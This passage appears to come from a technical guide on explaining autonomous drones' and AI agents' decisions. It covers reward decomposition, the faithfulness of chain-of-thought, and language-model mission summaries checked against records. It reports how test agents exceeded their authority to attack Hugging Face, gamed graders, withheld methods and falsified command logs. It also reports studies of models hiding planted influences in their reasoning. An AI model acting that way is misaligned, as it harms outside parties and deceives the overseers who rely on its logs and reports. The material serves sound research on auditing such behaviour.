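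A recent experiment suggests how much such tests can add. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) trained three policies for Crafter, a survival game, with different preferences, such as finding diamonds or avoiding fights. They scored each explanation by using it to predict what the policy would do in altered situations, then running the policy to check. A dashboard of standard tools, including SHAP, scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 means every prediction came true. A language model that used such tools to write its explanations scored 0.17. It scored 0.46 when it had to test its claims first by editing the situation and running the policy.

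The predictions come from the explanations, so an explanation that claims little may get an easier test. The tested explanations still did better on all four types of question, scoring 0.54 on why-questions against 0.31 for the dashboard. But over half of all the predictions failed, so even tested explanations should be treated with caution.

### Reward decomposition

Sometimes the reviewer wants to know what the system expected to gain. Reward decomposition divides the reward into named parts, such as finding vessels and saving energy, and estimates the future total for each part separately:

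Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a),

where s is the situation, a is the action and c runs over the parts. The reviewer then subtracts the values for one action from those for another. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the result a reward difference explanation.

Suppose the drone's planner had logged three parts of its scores for decision 9,337:

| | Finding vessels | Radio contact | Energy | Total |
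|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B | 0.50 | 0.24 | −0.10 | 0.64 |
| Stay with A | 0.52 | 0.12 | −0.06 | 0.58 |
| Difference | −0.02 | +0.12 | −0.04 | +0.06 |

B was slightly worse for finding vessels and used more energy, but its better radio contact outweighed both disadvantages. A shorter form, the minimal sufficient explanation, lists the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here it would list only the better radio contact.

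This is consistent with the replays, in which B's classifier score had the larger effect, because the two methods measure different things. The high classifier score made B almost as attractive as A for finding vessels, and radio contact then led the system to choose B. With a typical score, B would have been so much worse for finding vessels that radio contact couldn't have made up for it.

If a planner already adds up such parts, engineers only have to log them. With a learned policy, they have to plan for this before training, because a policy that learned only a single combined value has no separate parts to read after the mission. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes a design in which the policy learns a separate value function for each part. It reports that, in a check on a simulated driving task, the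 policy learned about as well as it would have without the division.

The parts are also predictions, which can be wrong. The drone may have expected better contact near B and found none, in which case the table would still be a faithful account of a bad decision. *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?* (Revell, 2023), a summary of British defence research, lists replay, Shapley values and reward decomposition as ways to explain why an agent acted. It warns evaluators to judge the agent's performance separately from the quality of the explanation.

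### Grouping actions into strategies

The methods so far explain one decision at a time, but a reviewer may want an explanation of a long series of actions as a whole. Wai, Geng and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this in *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* and tried it on learned policies in the strategy game StarCraft II. In the harder of two scenarios, four tanks had to defeat enemy units and reach a target.

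The method stores the tanks' actions in a memory model that groups similar events. It then merges neighbouring time steps, keeps the significant events and removes repetitions. This reduces one winning game of 254 steps to a table of 26 rows. In that game, the tanks move about for the first 56 steps, attack enemies 1, 2, 0 and 3 in turn until step 76, then travel to the target.

From step 77 onwards, every row of the table includes "no_op", the code for doing nothing. In the standard version of this test environment, only destroyed units do nothing, so at least one tank had probably been destroyed by then, though a reader could easily think it was waiting.

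Wai and colleagues showed people videos of games with and without the explanations and asked them to rate clarity, usefulness and satisfaction. Overall agreement was 86.67% for the simpler scenario and 83.33% for the harder one. These ratings are evidence that the explanations are plausible, but they don't show whether the policies followed anything like the strategies people saw in the table.

The table contains directions and targets, but a phrase such as "clear the defenders, then advance" adds a purpose that isn't in the table. The tanks may have attacked only because enemies came within range. Similarly, a reviewer could describe the drone's flight towards B as "investigating a suspicious vessel" or "regaining radio contact", and the recorded positions would fit both descriptions.

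A name for the drone's behaviour is more useful if the reviewer treats it as a prediction. If the drone was regaining contact, it should also leave A for an empty patch of sea with a better signal. If it was investigating, it should go to B even when the signal there is worse. An engineer can replay both situations to check. Without such a test, it's safer to write "flew towards B" in the report and leave the purpose open.

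The table below matches each method to the software it suits and the mistake that a reviewer is most likely to make with it.

| Method | Decision-maker | Access needed | Question it answers | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule or behaviour-tree trace | Rules, behaviour trees | Entries written by the rules as they run | Which conditions led to this action? | Overlooking a second route to the same action |
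| Planner trace | Planners | Options, scores and expected states | What did it expect from each option? | Taking a guess about a hidden fact for a record |
| Surrogate tree | Any, mainly learned policies | Many recorded inputs and actions | Which inputs predict its actions? | Trusting overall agreement when the tree fails at critical moments |
| Gradient saliency map | Neural networks | The network's weights | Which inputs is the output most sensitive to? | Reading a human concept into a highlighted area |
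| Shapley values | Any that engineers can run on altered inputs | A working copy and a baseline | What share of the result belongs to each input? | Missing inputs that act together, or explaining a surrogate by mistake |
| Reward decomposition | Planners, and policies trained with separate rewards | Separate values for each part of the reward | What did it expect to gain over the alternative? | Taking an expected gain for a real one |
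| Strategy grouping | Any, including teams of agents | Sequences of actions | What pattern did the actions form? | Adding a purpose that the data don't contain |

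## Using a language-model agent's own stated reasoning as evidence

A language-model agent usually leaves a plain-language record of its reasons, but the stated reasons may not be what produced the action. Their value as evidence depends partly on when the agent wrote them and for whom.

Suppose a language-model agent had flown the survey drone. Just before turning at minute 31, it wrote, "B scores 0.71. Link is at 0.4 and should be better near B. Go to B." It then messaged a second drone, "Taking B, please cover A." After the drone landed, an engineer asked the agent why it had left A, and it replied that it had gone to investigate a suspicious vessel.

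The reasoning the model wrote before the turn could have influenced its choice. A language model produces text in small pieces, each of which becomes part of the input for the next, so the model had the sentence about the link in its input when it picked an action. That doesn't prove the link mattered, because the model might have gone to B whatever it had written.

The model's reply after landing can't have influenced the turn. The model reconstructed its reasons from the transcript, which doesn't contain the calculations inside the network that led to the choice. The reply may still help the engineer find the right passage in the log.

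The agent's message to the second drone was itself an action. It shows what the agent told the other drone and when, which may explain what that drone did next. But the message was meant to get A covered, so it didn't need to include the real reason for leaving.

Some models may not explain their reasoning at all. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) compared six models on items designed to elicit their reasoning. In one condition, GPT-5 gave the answer but declined to share its reasoning on 99 of 100 items, and no other model did so. The researchers defined "declined" after reading GPT-5's responses closely, so the figure partly reflects their definition. Still, anyone who plans to question an agent after a mission should check beforehand that it will explain its reasoning.

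### Planting a known influence

To measure how often stated reasoning leaves out a real influence, researchers need cases where they already know the influence. They create these cases in four steps.

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

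This is counterfactual replay with one extra step, which compares the result with what the model wrote.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added features to their prompts that hinted at an answer, such as an expert's supposed opinion. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations didn't mention the added features. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning at length before answering. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, its reasoning mentioned them in under 2% of cases.

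Young then ran a much larger version on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint in 41,832 runs. One kind only reordered the options, so it is hard to say what would count as acknowledging it. The other five changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size barely predicted it.

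DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the rate was higher because his hints were more explicit and his judge used a broader definition, and that the model may also have changed between the studies. A reviewer therefore can't apply one study's rate to another agent, or even to the same agent in a different setting.

The table shows how much the result depended on the hint and on the method of counting.

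| Planted hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel of models |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from a stolen key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

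The second method first searched for phrases such as "professor said" and counted any match, whereas Sonnet had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The results for the professor's opinion differed by 43 points, probably because the reasoning often mentioned the professor without saying that the opinion had determined the answer. Similarly, a drone agent that writes "link is at 0.4" has mentioned the link without giving it as a reason.

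Young also used keywords alone to compare the reasoning with the final answers. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93.0% and 0.0%. He interprets this as systematic suppression, which may be too strong, because the prompt told the models to select one answer and didn't ask what had influenced them. Either way, a reviewer who has only the final answers will miss most of what the reasoning would have revealed.

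An agent on a mission gets much of its information from software tools, not from a person. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) tested whether the source of information affects stated reasoning, which researchers usually call chain of thought. It gave 15 models the same cues about a preference, either in the user's message or in a tool's output. Models more often followed a cue without mentioning it when it came from a tool. The difference was clear for 14 of the 15 models and ranged from 3.6 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 22.9 for Qwen 3.5-4B. The drone's classifier score and link quality would also reach the agent as tool outputs, so experiments with hints in the user's message may overestimate how often the agent would mention the information it followed.

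An unmentioned influence can also affect the reasoning at different stages. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) examined reasoning in which a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 followed a planted cue to a wrong answer without mentioning the cue. The probability of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the text when the cue was misleading evidence, and nearly three-quarters of the way through when it was the answer itself. The study had no matching set of reasoning without a cue, so the later rise may partly reflect when models normally settle on an answer. But the early rise suggests that planted evidence can steer an argument well before its conclusion, so a reviewer should examine more than the last few sentences.

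At these rates, a reviewer can conclude little from a factor's absence in the agent's stated reasoning. Suppose the reviewer thinks there's a 50% chance that the weak link influenced the drone, and then finds no mention of it in the reasoning. If agents mention a real influence 69.7% of the time and never mention a factor that had no effect, the chance that the link mattered falls only to 23%. With the 25% rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it falls to 43%.

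### When the task is too hard to do without writing

Most of the planted hints give the model an answer, which it can use without working anything out. When a task takes many steps of calculation, though, the model may need to write down intermediate results to use later, because it can do only a limited amount of computation before each piece of text. If it can't do the task without writing them down, a reader has a much better chance of seeing how it reached its decision.

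*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested this on eleven models by repeating an experiment that Emmons and colleagues published in 2025. The simple hint gave the planted answer in a block of metadata in the prompt. The complex hint required the model to calculate which letter it pointed to. The earlier result held across the new set of models. When using a hint required computation, readers could still detect its use from the reasoning.

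In the original design, a model might have followed a hint only because it couldn't answer the question. The replication therefore tested each model on 60 questions it could answer correctly, which roughly halved how often Gemini 2.5 Flash took the complex hint. It also replaced manual inspection with a language-model judge, which made it practical to test eleven models but introduced another possible source of error.

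*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) counted the steps in a model's reasoning that affected its answer, with and without a cue suggesting an answer. Of 100 examples, the model switched to the suggested answer in 58, already agreed with it in 37 and resisted it in 5. The cue sharply reduced the number of steps that mattered, even in examples where the model would have given the same answer without it. When a model has an easy way to reach an answer, few of the steps in a long argument may affect that answer.

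The drone's agent can use B's score of 0.71 without writing out any reasoning, but it needs several calculations to decide whether the battery will last for a detour to B, a return to A and the flight home. If it got those calculations right without calling other software, the figures in its reasoning are probably the ones it used. That inference becomes less reliable as models get better at calculating without writing out the steps. Young also cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in text that people can't interpret.

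An agent's stated reasoning is weaker evidence of why it made a choice if the reasoning is only convincing than if the agent needed it to calculate the answer. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave one model's reasoning to other models after software had removed any explicit statement of the answer. On a set of medical calculations, agreement among the five models rose from 25% to as much as 66%, and some of the added agreement was on wrong answers. So if a second model reads the drone agent's reasoning and also chooses B, the engineer learns that the argument leads to B, but the first model may still have chosen B for another reason.

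### How METR investigated OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows what it takes to establish many agents' motives from their own words. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

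OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes).

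Nobody could read all of that in six days. The investigators sorted the messages by type with simple text patterns and left most of the other analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The model searched every transcript twelve times, each time for one kind of behavior, such as deceiving people or considering whether to alert them. It rated each example's importance from 1 to 5 and explained the context. Other agents then studied the highest-rated examples and a random sample of the rest, and the investigators read selected passages themselves.

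They also checked how much of the relevant activity their transcripts covered. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only around 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and had an agent look for the author of each. The agent found the exact action that posted 93 of them, identified a known or likely author for 6 more, and failed on 1. METR concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the board's activity. The tracing also helped confirm who had written the messages. Anyone could post under any name, and one agent reported impersonating another by accident.

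To find out why agents joined the attack, an analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled every motive it found in their reasoning, and most agents had several.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the software that would score its task, or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
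| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target of its task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis agent judged that understanding the scoring was the main motive for about 60% of the 100 agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two most common motives were often hard to tell apart. The agents had an average of 3.7 labels each, and the table can't show which of those motives an agent would have acted on alone. All 100 had joined, so the counts also can't show whether agents that stayed out had the same interests.

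Counterfactual replay could have helped, but about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal model that OpenAI had since deactivated. METR therefore couldn't rerun that model in the same situation with one factor removed, such as its interest in the scoring, to see whether it would still have joined.

The agents' reasoning was most useful for explaining behavior that otherwise made little sense. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers to their tasks, and OpenAI's test would have accepted them. Yet they spent days on elaborate ways to cheat, because they expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject any improperly obtained answer. There was no such grader. The expectation appears in many agents' private reasoning, in their messages and in their conduct; for instance, they warned newcomers not to look at the answers. Because these sources agree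 so closely, the explanation is much better supported than the label counts are.

There's also good evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators found similar statements in many transcripts and no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of its task.

The agents' private reasoning sometimes revealed what their messages left out. One agent considered keeping a method off the board so that other agents wouldn't use it and prompt a fix. A reviewer who read only the messages would have seen no sign of this. Agents also described harmful submissions blandly in public, so text written for others could be misleading as well as incomplete.

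The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, agents had made a recorded command or its output differ from what actually ran. A reviewer would normally check an agent's words against its action log, but here the words helped expose false entries in the log. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler cases. Its first search for deception had missed the tampering.

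METR acknowledges that its main tool, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case described a malicious submission without making clear that it was malicious. An analysis agent also invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved, and the investigators say they might not have noticed if it had lied. They call their answers preliminary and are less confident in them than in findings about simpler incidents. Outside readers can check less than the investigators could, because OpenAI limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning.

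### Which claims to accept

If the log is intact, a reviewer can accept that the agent wrote the text at the recorded time and had the information the text contains. For example, an agent that wrote "link is at 0.4" before turning had the link reading, and an agent that wrote down the limits of its authority before exceeding them had those limits available. A reviewer can also provisionally accept the intermediate results of a long calculation if the agent couldn't have done the calculation without writing it out and the agent's action follows from the result.

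Claims about events need a second source. If the agent writes that it reported leaving A, the reviewer should look for the report in both the drone's log and the ground station's. A message to another agent is good evidence of what the recipient was told, but its content needs the same checks. The agent's account after the mission can help the reviewer decide where to look, but every reason in it needs support from something recorded at the time or from a new test.

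Any claim that the agent acted because of some factor needs a counterfactual replay that changes the factor and has the agent write new reasoning in every run. If the engineer tested a stronger link but kept the old reasoning, the agent would still read that the link was weak. The same test is needed before ruling out a factor that the reasoning never mentions.

When the model can no longer be run, the reviewer should attribute the stated reason to the agent in the report. The report can state "the agent wrote that contact should be better near B" as fact because it is in the record, but "the agent left A to regain contact" is still a hypothesis.

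## Writing the mission summary with a language model

After the replays, the engineer has a timeline of the flight, a list of decisions to review and some evidence about why the drone left A. The commander wants a page. A language model can write one in seconds, but the result depends heavily on what someone gives it to work from. If the engineer pastes in the log for minute 31 and asks for one sentence, the model might write:

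> With its battery down to 38%, the drone left A to inspect B, its likely vessel of interest.

The sentence is short and clear, so many commanders would read it and move on, even though it doesn't show which records the model used or which parts are guesses. To produce a summary that someone can check, the engineer has to do most of the work before the model writes anything.

### From record to draft

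1. Put the record in order. Each entry in the merged timeline needs consistent units and the name of the machine or person behind it.
2. Select the evidence. For every decision on the review list, the program copies the same fields: inputs, options, scores, chosen action and human commands. It also copies every failure and every gap in the log, whether or not they look relevant.
3. Add computed facts and replay results. Ordinary code works out durations, distances and differences, so the language model doesn't have to do arithmetic.
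4. Draft. The model receives the resulting evidence sheet with instructions to use nothing else.
5. Attach a record reference to every claim. Each item on the sheet has a label, and the model adds the label to each statement that depends on it. A program flags any sentence without one.
6. Mark what is unknown. The sheet lists relevant questions that the record can't answer, and the summary has to include them.

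For minute 31, the sheet might look like this. In this version of the example, the ground station's log for that minute is missing.

| Label | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Drone's command log | "Follow A" at 2 min 10 s; no later command |
| D1 | Decision 9,337 | Left A for B at 31 min 7.4 s; battery 38%, link quality 0.4, wind 9 m/s, score for B 0.71 |
| F1 | Computed | Left A 28 min 57 s after the order to follow it |
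| R1 | Replay, 100 runs per condition | Went to B in 92 runs as recorded, 11 with a typical score for B, 35 with a typical link, 90 with a fuller battery |
| U1 | Unknown | What kind of vessel B was |
| U2 | Unknown | Whether the ground station sent a command that never arrived |

From this sheet, the model could write:

> At 31 min 7.4 s, about 29 minutes after being ordered to follow A, the drone left A for B (D1, F1). Its log contains no command to leave (C1). It went to B in 92 of 100 replays, but in only 11 when B had a typical classifier score and 35 when the radio link was typical (R1). With a fuller battery, it still went in 90 (R1). The record doesn't establish what kind of vessel B was (U1) or whether the ground station sent a command that never arrived (U2).

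This version is nearly five times as long as the first. A commander with only a minute to read it may resent the length, but can trace every number in it to a record.

A model can put the label "D1" after a claim that D1 doesn't support, so somebody still has to compare each claim with the record. But with the labels, the checker doesn't have to search through 36,000 decisions for the right one.

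Whoever writes the selection rules in step 2 has a lot of influence over the summary. If the sheet leaves out link quality, even a good model can't report that the link was weak. The program should therefore copy the same fields for every decision, rather than let the model choose the ones that seem to form a narrative.

### Structure, then generate

The alternative is to give the model the whole log. At 72 MB of plain text, the drone's log would be roughly 18 million tokens, which is probably too much for a model to process at once. Most of the entries would also be routine.

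Ma and colleagues found that language-model tools for summarising software logs typically follow a pattern they call "structure-then-generate". The tool groups log entries by time, component or severity and picks out errors and representative lines, then has the model write the summary. They conclude that the most effective systems don't summarise raw logs directly, and that a summary's quality depends heavily on which part of the log the model is given. That seems right to me on engineering grounds, but they discuss only a few summarisation systems and give no comparative figures.

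Liu, Bahety and Song (2023) did make a direct comparison in *REFLECT*, using robots that do kitchen chores. They planted 100 failures in a simulated kitchen and collected 30 more with a real robot arm that a person steered. Their software converts images, sounds and the robot's state into short text descriptions. It keeps a moment if the objects in view change, a sound starts or stops, or the robot finishes a subgoal such as putting a pot in the sink.

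The software then prompts GPT-4 in stages. For each subgoal, GPT-4 has to answer yes or no: did the robot achieve it? After the first "no", GPT-4 receives the events up to that point and has to explain what went wrong. If every answer is "yes" but the task still failed, GPT-4 looks for a mistake in the plan. In one case, a robot reached the stove at 44 seconds with nothing in its gripper. The event list included the sound of something dropping at 36 seconds, so GPT-4 could trace the failure to that moment.

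The table shows the percentage of explanations that human judges considered correct and informative. Execution failures are actions that went wrong, and planning failures are faulty plans.

| What GPT-4 worked from | Simulated execution failures | Simulated planning failures | Real execution failures | Real planning failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model's own summary of the sensor text | 55.8 | 57.9 | 37.5 | 64.3 |
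| Structured summary, one open question | 46.5 | 61.4 | 43.8 | 71.4 |
| Only the situation at the end of each subgoal | 76.7 | 71.9 | 56.3 | 71.4 |
| Structured summary, questions in stages | 88.4 | 84.2 | 68.8 | 78.6 |

When a language model summarized the sensor text freely, it sometimes left out the cause of a failure. In one simulated case, the robot failed to pick up an egg because the fridge was closed. The free summary mentioned the failed attempt and the empty gripper but not the fridge, so the explanation left it out too.

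Most of the improvement came from asking narrow questions in a sensible order, not from structure alone. With a single open question, the structured summary did worse than the free one on simulated execution failures. An engineer can apply this by having the model determine whether the drone met each requirement before writing about the whole flight.

The simulated tests were favourable because the software had perfect information about the objects and their states. The real tests were small, and the percentages for real execution failures correspond to 11 correct explanations out of 16 for the full method and 6 for the free summary. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one would probably keep more of the important details, but no model can report that a fridge is closed if its input doesn't include that fact. Removing sound from the input lowered the full method's score on real execution failures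 from 68.8% to 50%.

*REFLECT* also answers an easier question than the one about minute 31. A closed fridge explains why the robot couldn't pick up the egg, but not why its planner omitted the step of opening the fridge.

*I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) took a similar approach, selecting key events and adding to the narration as the robot worked. The robot had no microphone, so the comparison with the older *REFLECT* method left out sound, which may have put *REFLECT* at a disadvantage.

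### Asking questions of a robot's log

Other early studies had language models answer questions from robot logs. *Using Large Language Models for Interpreting Autonomous Robots Behaviors* (González-Santamarta, Fernández-Becerra and colleagues, 2023) compared three models on logs from ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots. The questions were about start-up messages, warnings and planning entries. GPT-4 did best, but its answers to "why" and "how" questions weren't complete enough for everyone who might ask them.

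A year later, in *Explaining Autonomy*, Sobrín-Hidalgo, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024) added retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of text for the passages most relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. They tested the system on a navigation task from a European robotics competition and had technical users rate its explanations in a questionnaire.

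Gu and colleagues, whose own review tool includes a GPT-4 chat window, report that the first study had significant problems with accuracy and that the explanations in the second were clear but not consistently accurate. The two studies used different tests, so they don't show how much retrieval helped. Scheltinga and Pek (2024), in *Explaining Robot Failures in ROS using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, also describe such answers as inconsistent in quality, and tried to improve them by training a model further on the task.

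The models behind these results are now outdated, but retrieval has a weakness with mission logs that a better model won't necessarily fix. The search usually favours passages that resemble the question. For "Why did the drone leave A?", it will tend to find entries about A and about leaving, but may miss one that reads "link quality 0.4". It also can't find a command that nobody sent. For known decision points, it's safer to have a program copy the same fields every time and to use retrieval only for unexpected follow-up questions.

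A time limit can also exclude the evidence. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) covers a hospital patrol robot and a kitchen assistant. In one of its designs, one model writes an explanation from relevant descriptions of the robot's abilities and its last five minutes of activity. If the system has stored information about what the user knows, a second model uses it to adapt the explanation. Five minutes may be enough in a kitchen, but at minute 31 of the drone's flight, that limit would exclude the order to follow A.

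The prompt in that study also has the model answer as if it were the robot. Reviewers should avoid this after a mission, though it may suit a conversation in a hospital corridor. A sentence such as "I went to B because it looked suspicious" reads like the decision-maker's own account, when a separate program wrote it from a few log entries.

### Describing a learned policy

A learned policy doesn't log reasons for its decisions, so the language model must be given another source for its explanation. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, trained a decision tree to imitate a policy, then gave a language model the tree's path for the decision being explained. The policies controlled an engineer that cleared rubble and a medic that rescued victims in a simulated search and rescue mission across 20 rooms.

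The researchers knew that some agents explored every room before doing anything else, while others dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them. The most revealing tests used moments when both strategies would lead to the same next action. For the agents that explored first, the model identified the strategy in 18 of 20 cases when it had the tree's path. It identified the strategy in none of the 20 when it had a sample of the policy's past observations and actions instead, or when it had only the current situation.

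The model had assumed that the agents were heading straight for rubble or victims, as a sensible rescuer might. It made the same assumption about agents that ignored both and followed a fixed route. When given the tree's path, it recognised the fixed route in 80% of cases, compared with 5% and 0% for the other two inputs. When given the sample of past actions, it correctly predicted those agents' next move 65% of the time but never gave the right reason for the move.

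The tree's path also reduced invented facts and reasoning. Depending on the situation, 0% to 15% of the explanations based on the path contained something made up, compared with 12% to 60% of those based only on the current situation. Giving the model the sample of past actions sometimes made it invent more than giving it no information about the policy. Extra data evidently helps only if the model can infer what the data imply.

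Zhang and colleagues showed 40 people pairs of explanations and collected 1,106 judgements of which was more helpful. People preferred explanations based on the tree's path to those based on past actions, and they didn't prefer a human expert's explanations to the path-based ones. About half of the explanations based on past actions contained invented information, but this made no significant difference to people's choices. Either they didn't notice the inventions or they didn't mind them, so asking readers which summaries they like may not show which are accurate.

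Newer models may invent less, but they will still have to guess when the evidence fits two strategies. The tree is also a surrogate, and if it gives the wrong reason for a decision, the language model will repeat that reason in fluent prose.

### Rewriting sentences that a program has already written

A more cautious design gives the model finished statements and has it only rewrite them. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) starts with an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations that lets software draw logical conclusions from recorded facts. A robot and a person together inspected a tray of 12 computer drive cases 18 times. The software compared every pair of runs, 153 in all, and wrote out the differences.

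Its sentences were accurate but hard to read. A typical fragment was "'Plan X makespan' has value '28.20'", where "makespan" means the total time. A language model small enough to run on one graphics card turned this into "Plan X takes 28.20 time units". At the most detailed level, the average text shrank from 1,789 words to 132.

The researchers have only weak evidence for their conclusion that the rewriting preserved the meaning. They compared how often each word appeared before and after rewriting, ignoring very common words, and got average similarities of 0.71 to 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. A rewrite that swapped the two plans, calling the slower one faster, could get the same score. They ran no user study, but they read through the outputs for anything unexpected and found one bad failure, in which the model turned 4,876 words into a 941-word list that was even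 harder to read by their measure.

Their example also shows how a faithful rewrite can mislead. The program's text gave no unit for the total time, so the model wrote "time units". The model also kept the claim that Plan X was "cheaper". In this experiment, cost meant the number of times the robot had low confidence in its own inspection, which readers would not guess from "cheaper". An evidence sheet should therefore include definitions as well as units.

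When the researchers asked for a shorter version, the average length at the most detailed level fell from 121 words to 61, and similarity to the original text fell from 0.79 to 0.71. Each round of shortening can lose a qualification. If the commander wants a shorter summary of the drone's flight, the model should write a new one from the evidence sheet rather than shorten the previous draft.

### Typical errors

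The following sentences are invented, but each could easily appear in a summary of the drone's mission. Two of them use details from earlier versions of the example: the drone had 10 seconds to report leaving A, and a second drone was watching vessel C.

| Error | Sentence in the summary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invented motive | "The drone suspected B of smuggling." | The classifier gave B a score of 0.71; nothing refers to smuggling |
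| Cause inferred from sequence | "The wind rose, so the drone left A." | With less wind, it still went to B in 91 of 100 replays |
| Wrong time or unit | "The wind was 9 knots." | The wind was 9 m/s, or about 17 knots |
| Merged agents | "The drone went to B and lost C." | The second drone lost C when it came to cover A |
| Omitted failure | "The drone reported that it had left A." | The report went out 3.6 seconds after the deadline |
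| False certainty | "With a normal radio link, it would have stayed with A." | With a typical link, it still went to B in 35 of 100 replays |

Invented motives and inferred causes are the hardest to notice, because they usually fit the recorded facts. A useful rule is to require every sentence that gives a reason to cite a replay or some other test of the decision-maker. A program can flag sentences that contain words such as "because" or "therefore" but cite no test. It will miss implied reasons, so a person has to look for those.

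A model can easily make mistakes when it converts times. For example, writing 31 min 7 s as "31.7 minutes" moves the event 35 seconds later. Code should convert and format every quantity in advance, and the model should copy the results unchanged. The sheet should also give each drone its own name, since a model that reads two sets of entries about "the drone" may well combine them.

Omissions need a different remedy, because a model asked for a short summary has to leave things out and may omit a report that was 3.6 seconds late because it looks like a minor detail. The engineer shouldn't leave that choice to the model. A program can add the full list of failures and missed deadlines to the end of every summary, with wording generated by the program rather than the model.

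### When to use a template

A program can write that list of failures from a fixed template, like the answers in Full Spectrum Command's review tool. For a change of target, it could be:

> At [time], [drone] left [old target] for [new target]. Battery: [value]. Link quality: [value]. Last command received: [command] at [time].

A template always produces the same text from the same record. If a value is missing, the template leaves a visible gap, where a language model might fill in something plausible. An engineer can test the template once and use it for every flight, and reviewers comparing flights don't have to wonder whether a change in wording is meaningful. A template can still print a wrong value from the log, but it gives a motive only if the programmer wrote one into it.

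For short texts, a language model may add very little. At the least detailed level in the study by Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues, the program's text averaged 28 words and the model's 19, and the two did not differ significantly in how easy they were to read. The model's advantage appeared in the longer texts. People in the search and rescue study preferred the model's explanations to a template version of the same tree path, but invented facts in the explanations did not affect their preferences.

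Templates are better for the facts of a single event, lists of failures and anything that lawyers or accident investigators may later quote. They also suit messages that operators must act on at once. In *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues trained language models to write updates during a mission, when an operator has little time to check a sentence against the log.

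A language model is more useful than a template when the reviewer needs an account of a long stretch of flight that no programmer could have written a sentence for in advance. In the drone's report, a template could state what happened at minute 31, and a model could describe how the flight developed from then until minute 70, when the low battery forced the drone to return.

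## Checking the summary against the mission record

Comparing a summary with the mission record tests the summary's factual accuracy and its coverage, which is the share of important events it mentions. The comparison doesn't show whether the reason given for a decision was the real one.

A reviewer can do the check by hand in five steps.

1. Split the summary into single claims, each of which could be true or false on its own.
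2. For each claim, find the entry in the mission record that bears on it.
3. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or uncheckable.
4. Have someone who hasn't read the summary list the important events of the mission.
5. Count how many of those events the summary mentions.

Step 2 should use the mission record, not the evidence sheet the model worked from. If the sheet gave the wind speed in the wrong unit, a summary that copied it would match the sheet and still be wrong.

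### Scoring the drone's summary

Suppose the summary of the survey drone's flight contains 20 claims. The record supports 18, contradicts 1 and doesn't contain enough information to check the other. The table shows four of the claims.

| Claim | Mission record | Result |
|---|---|---|
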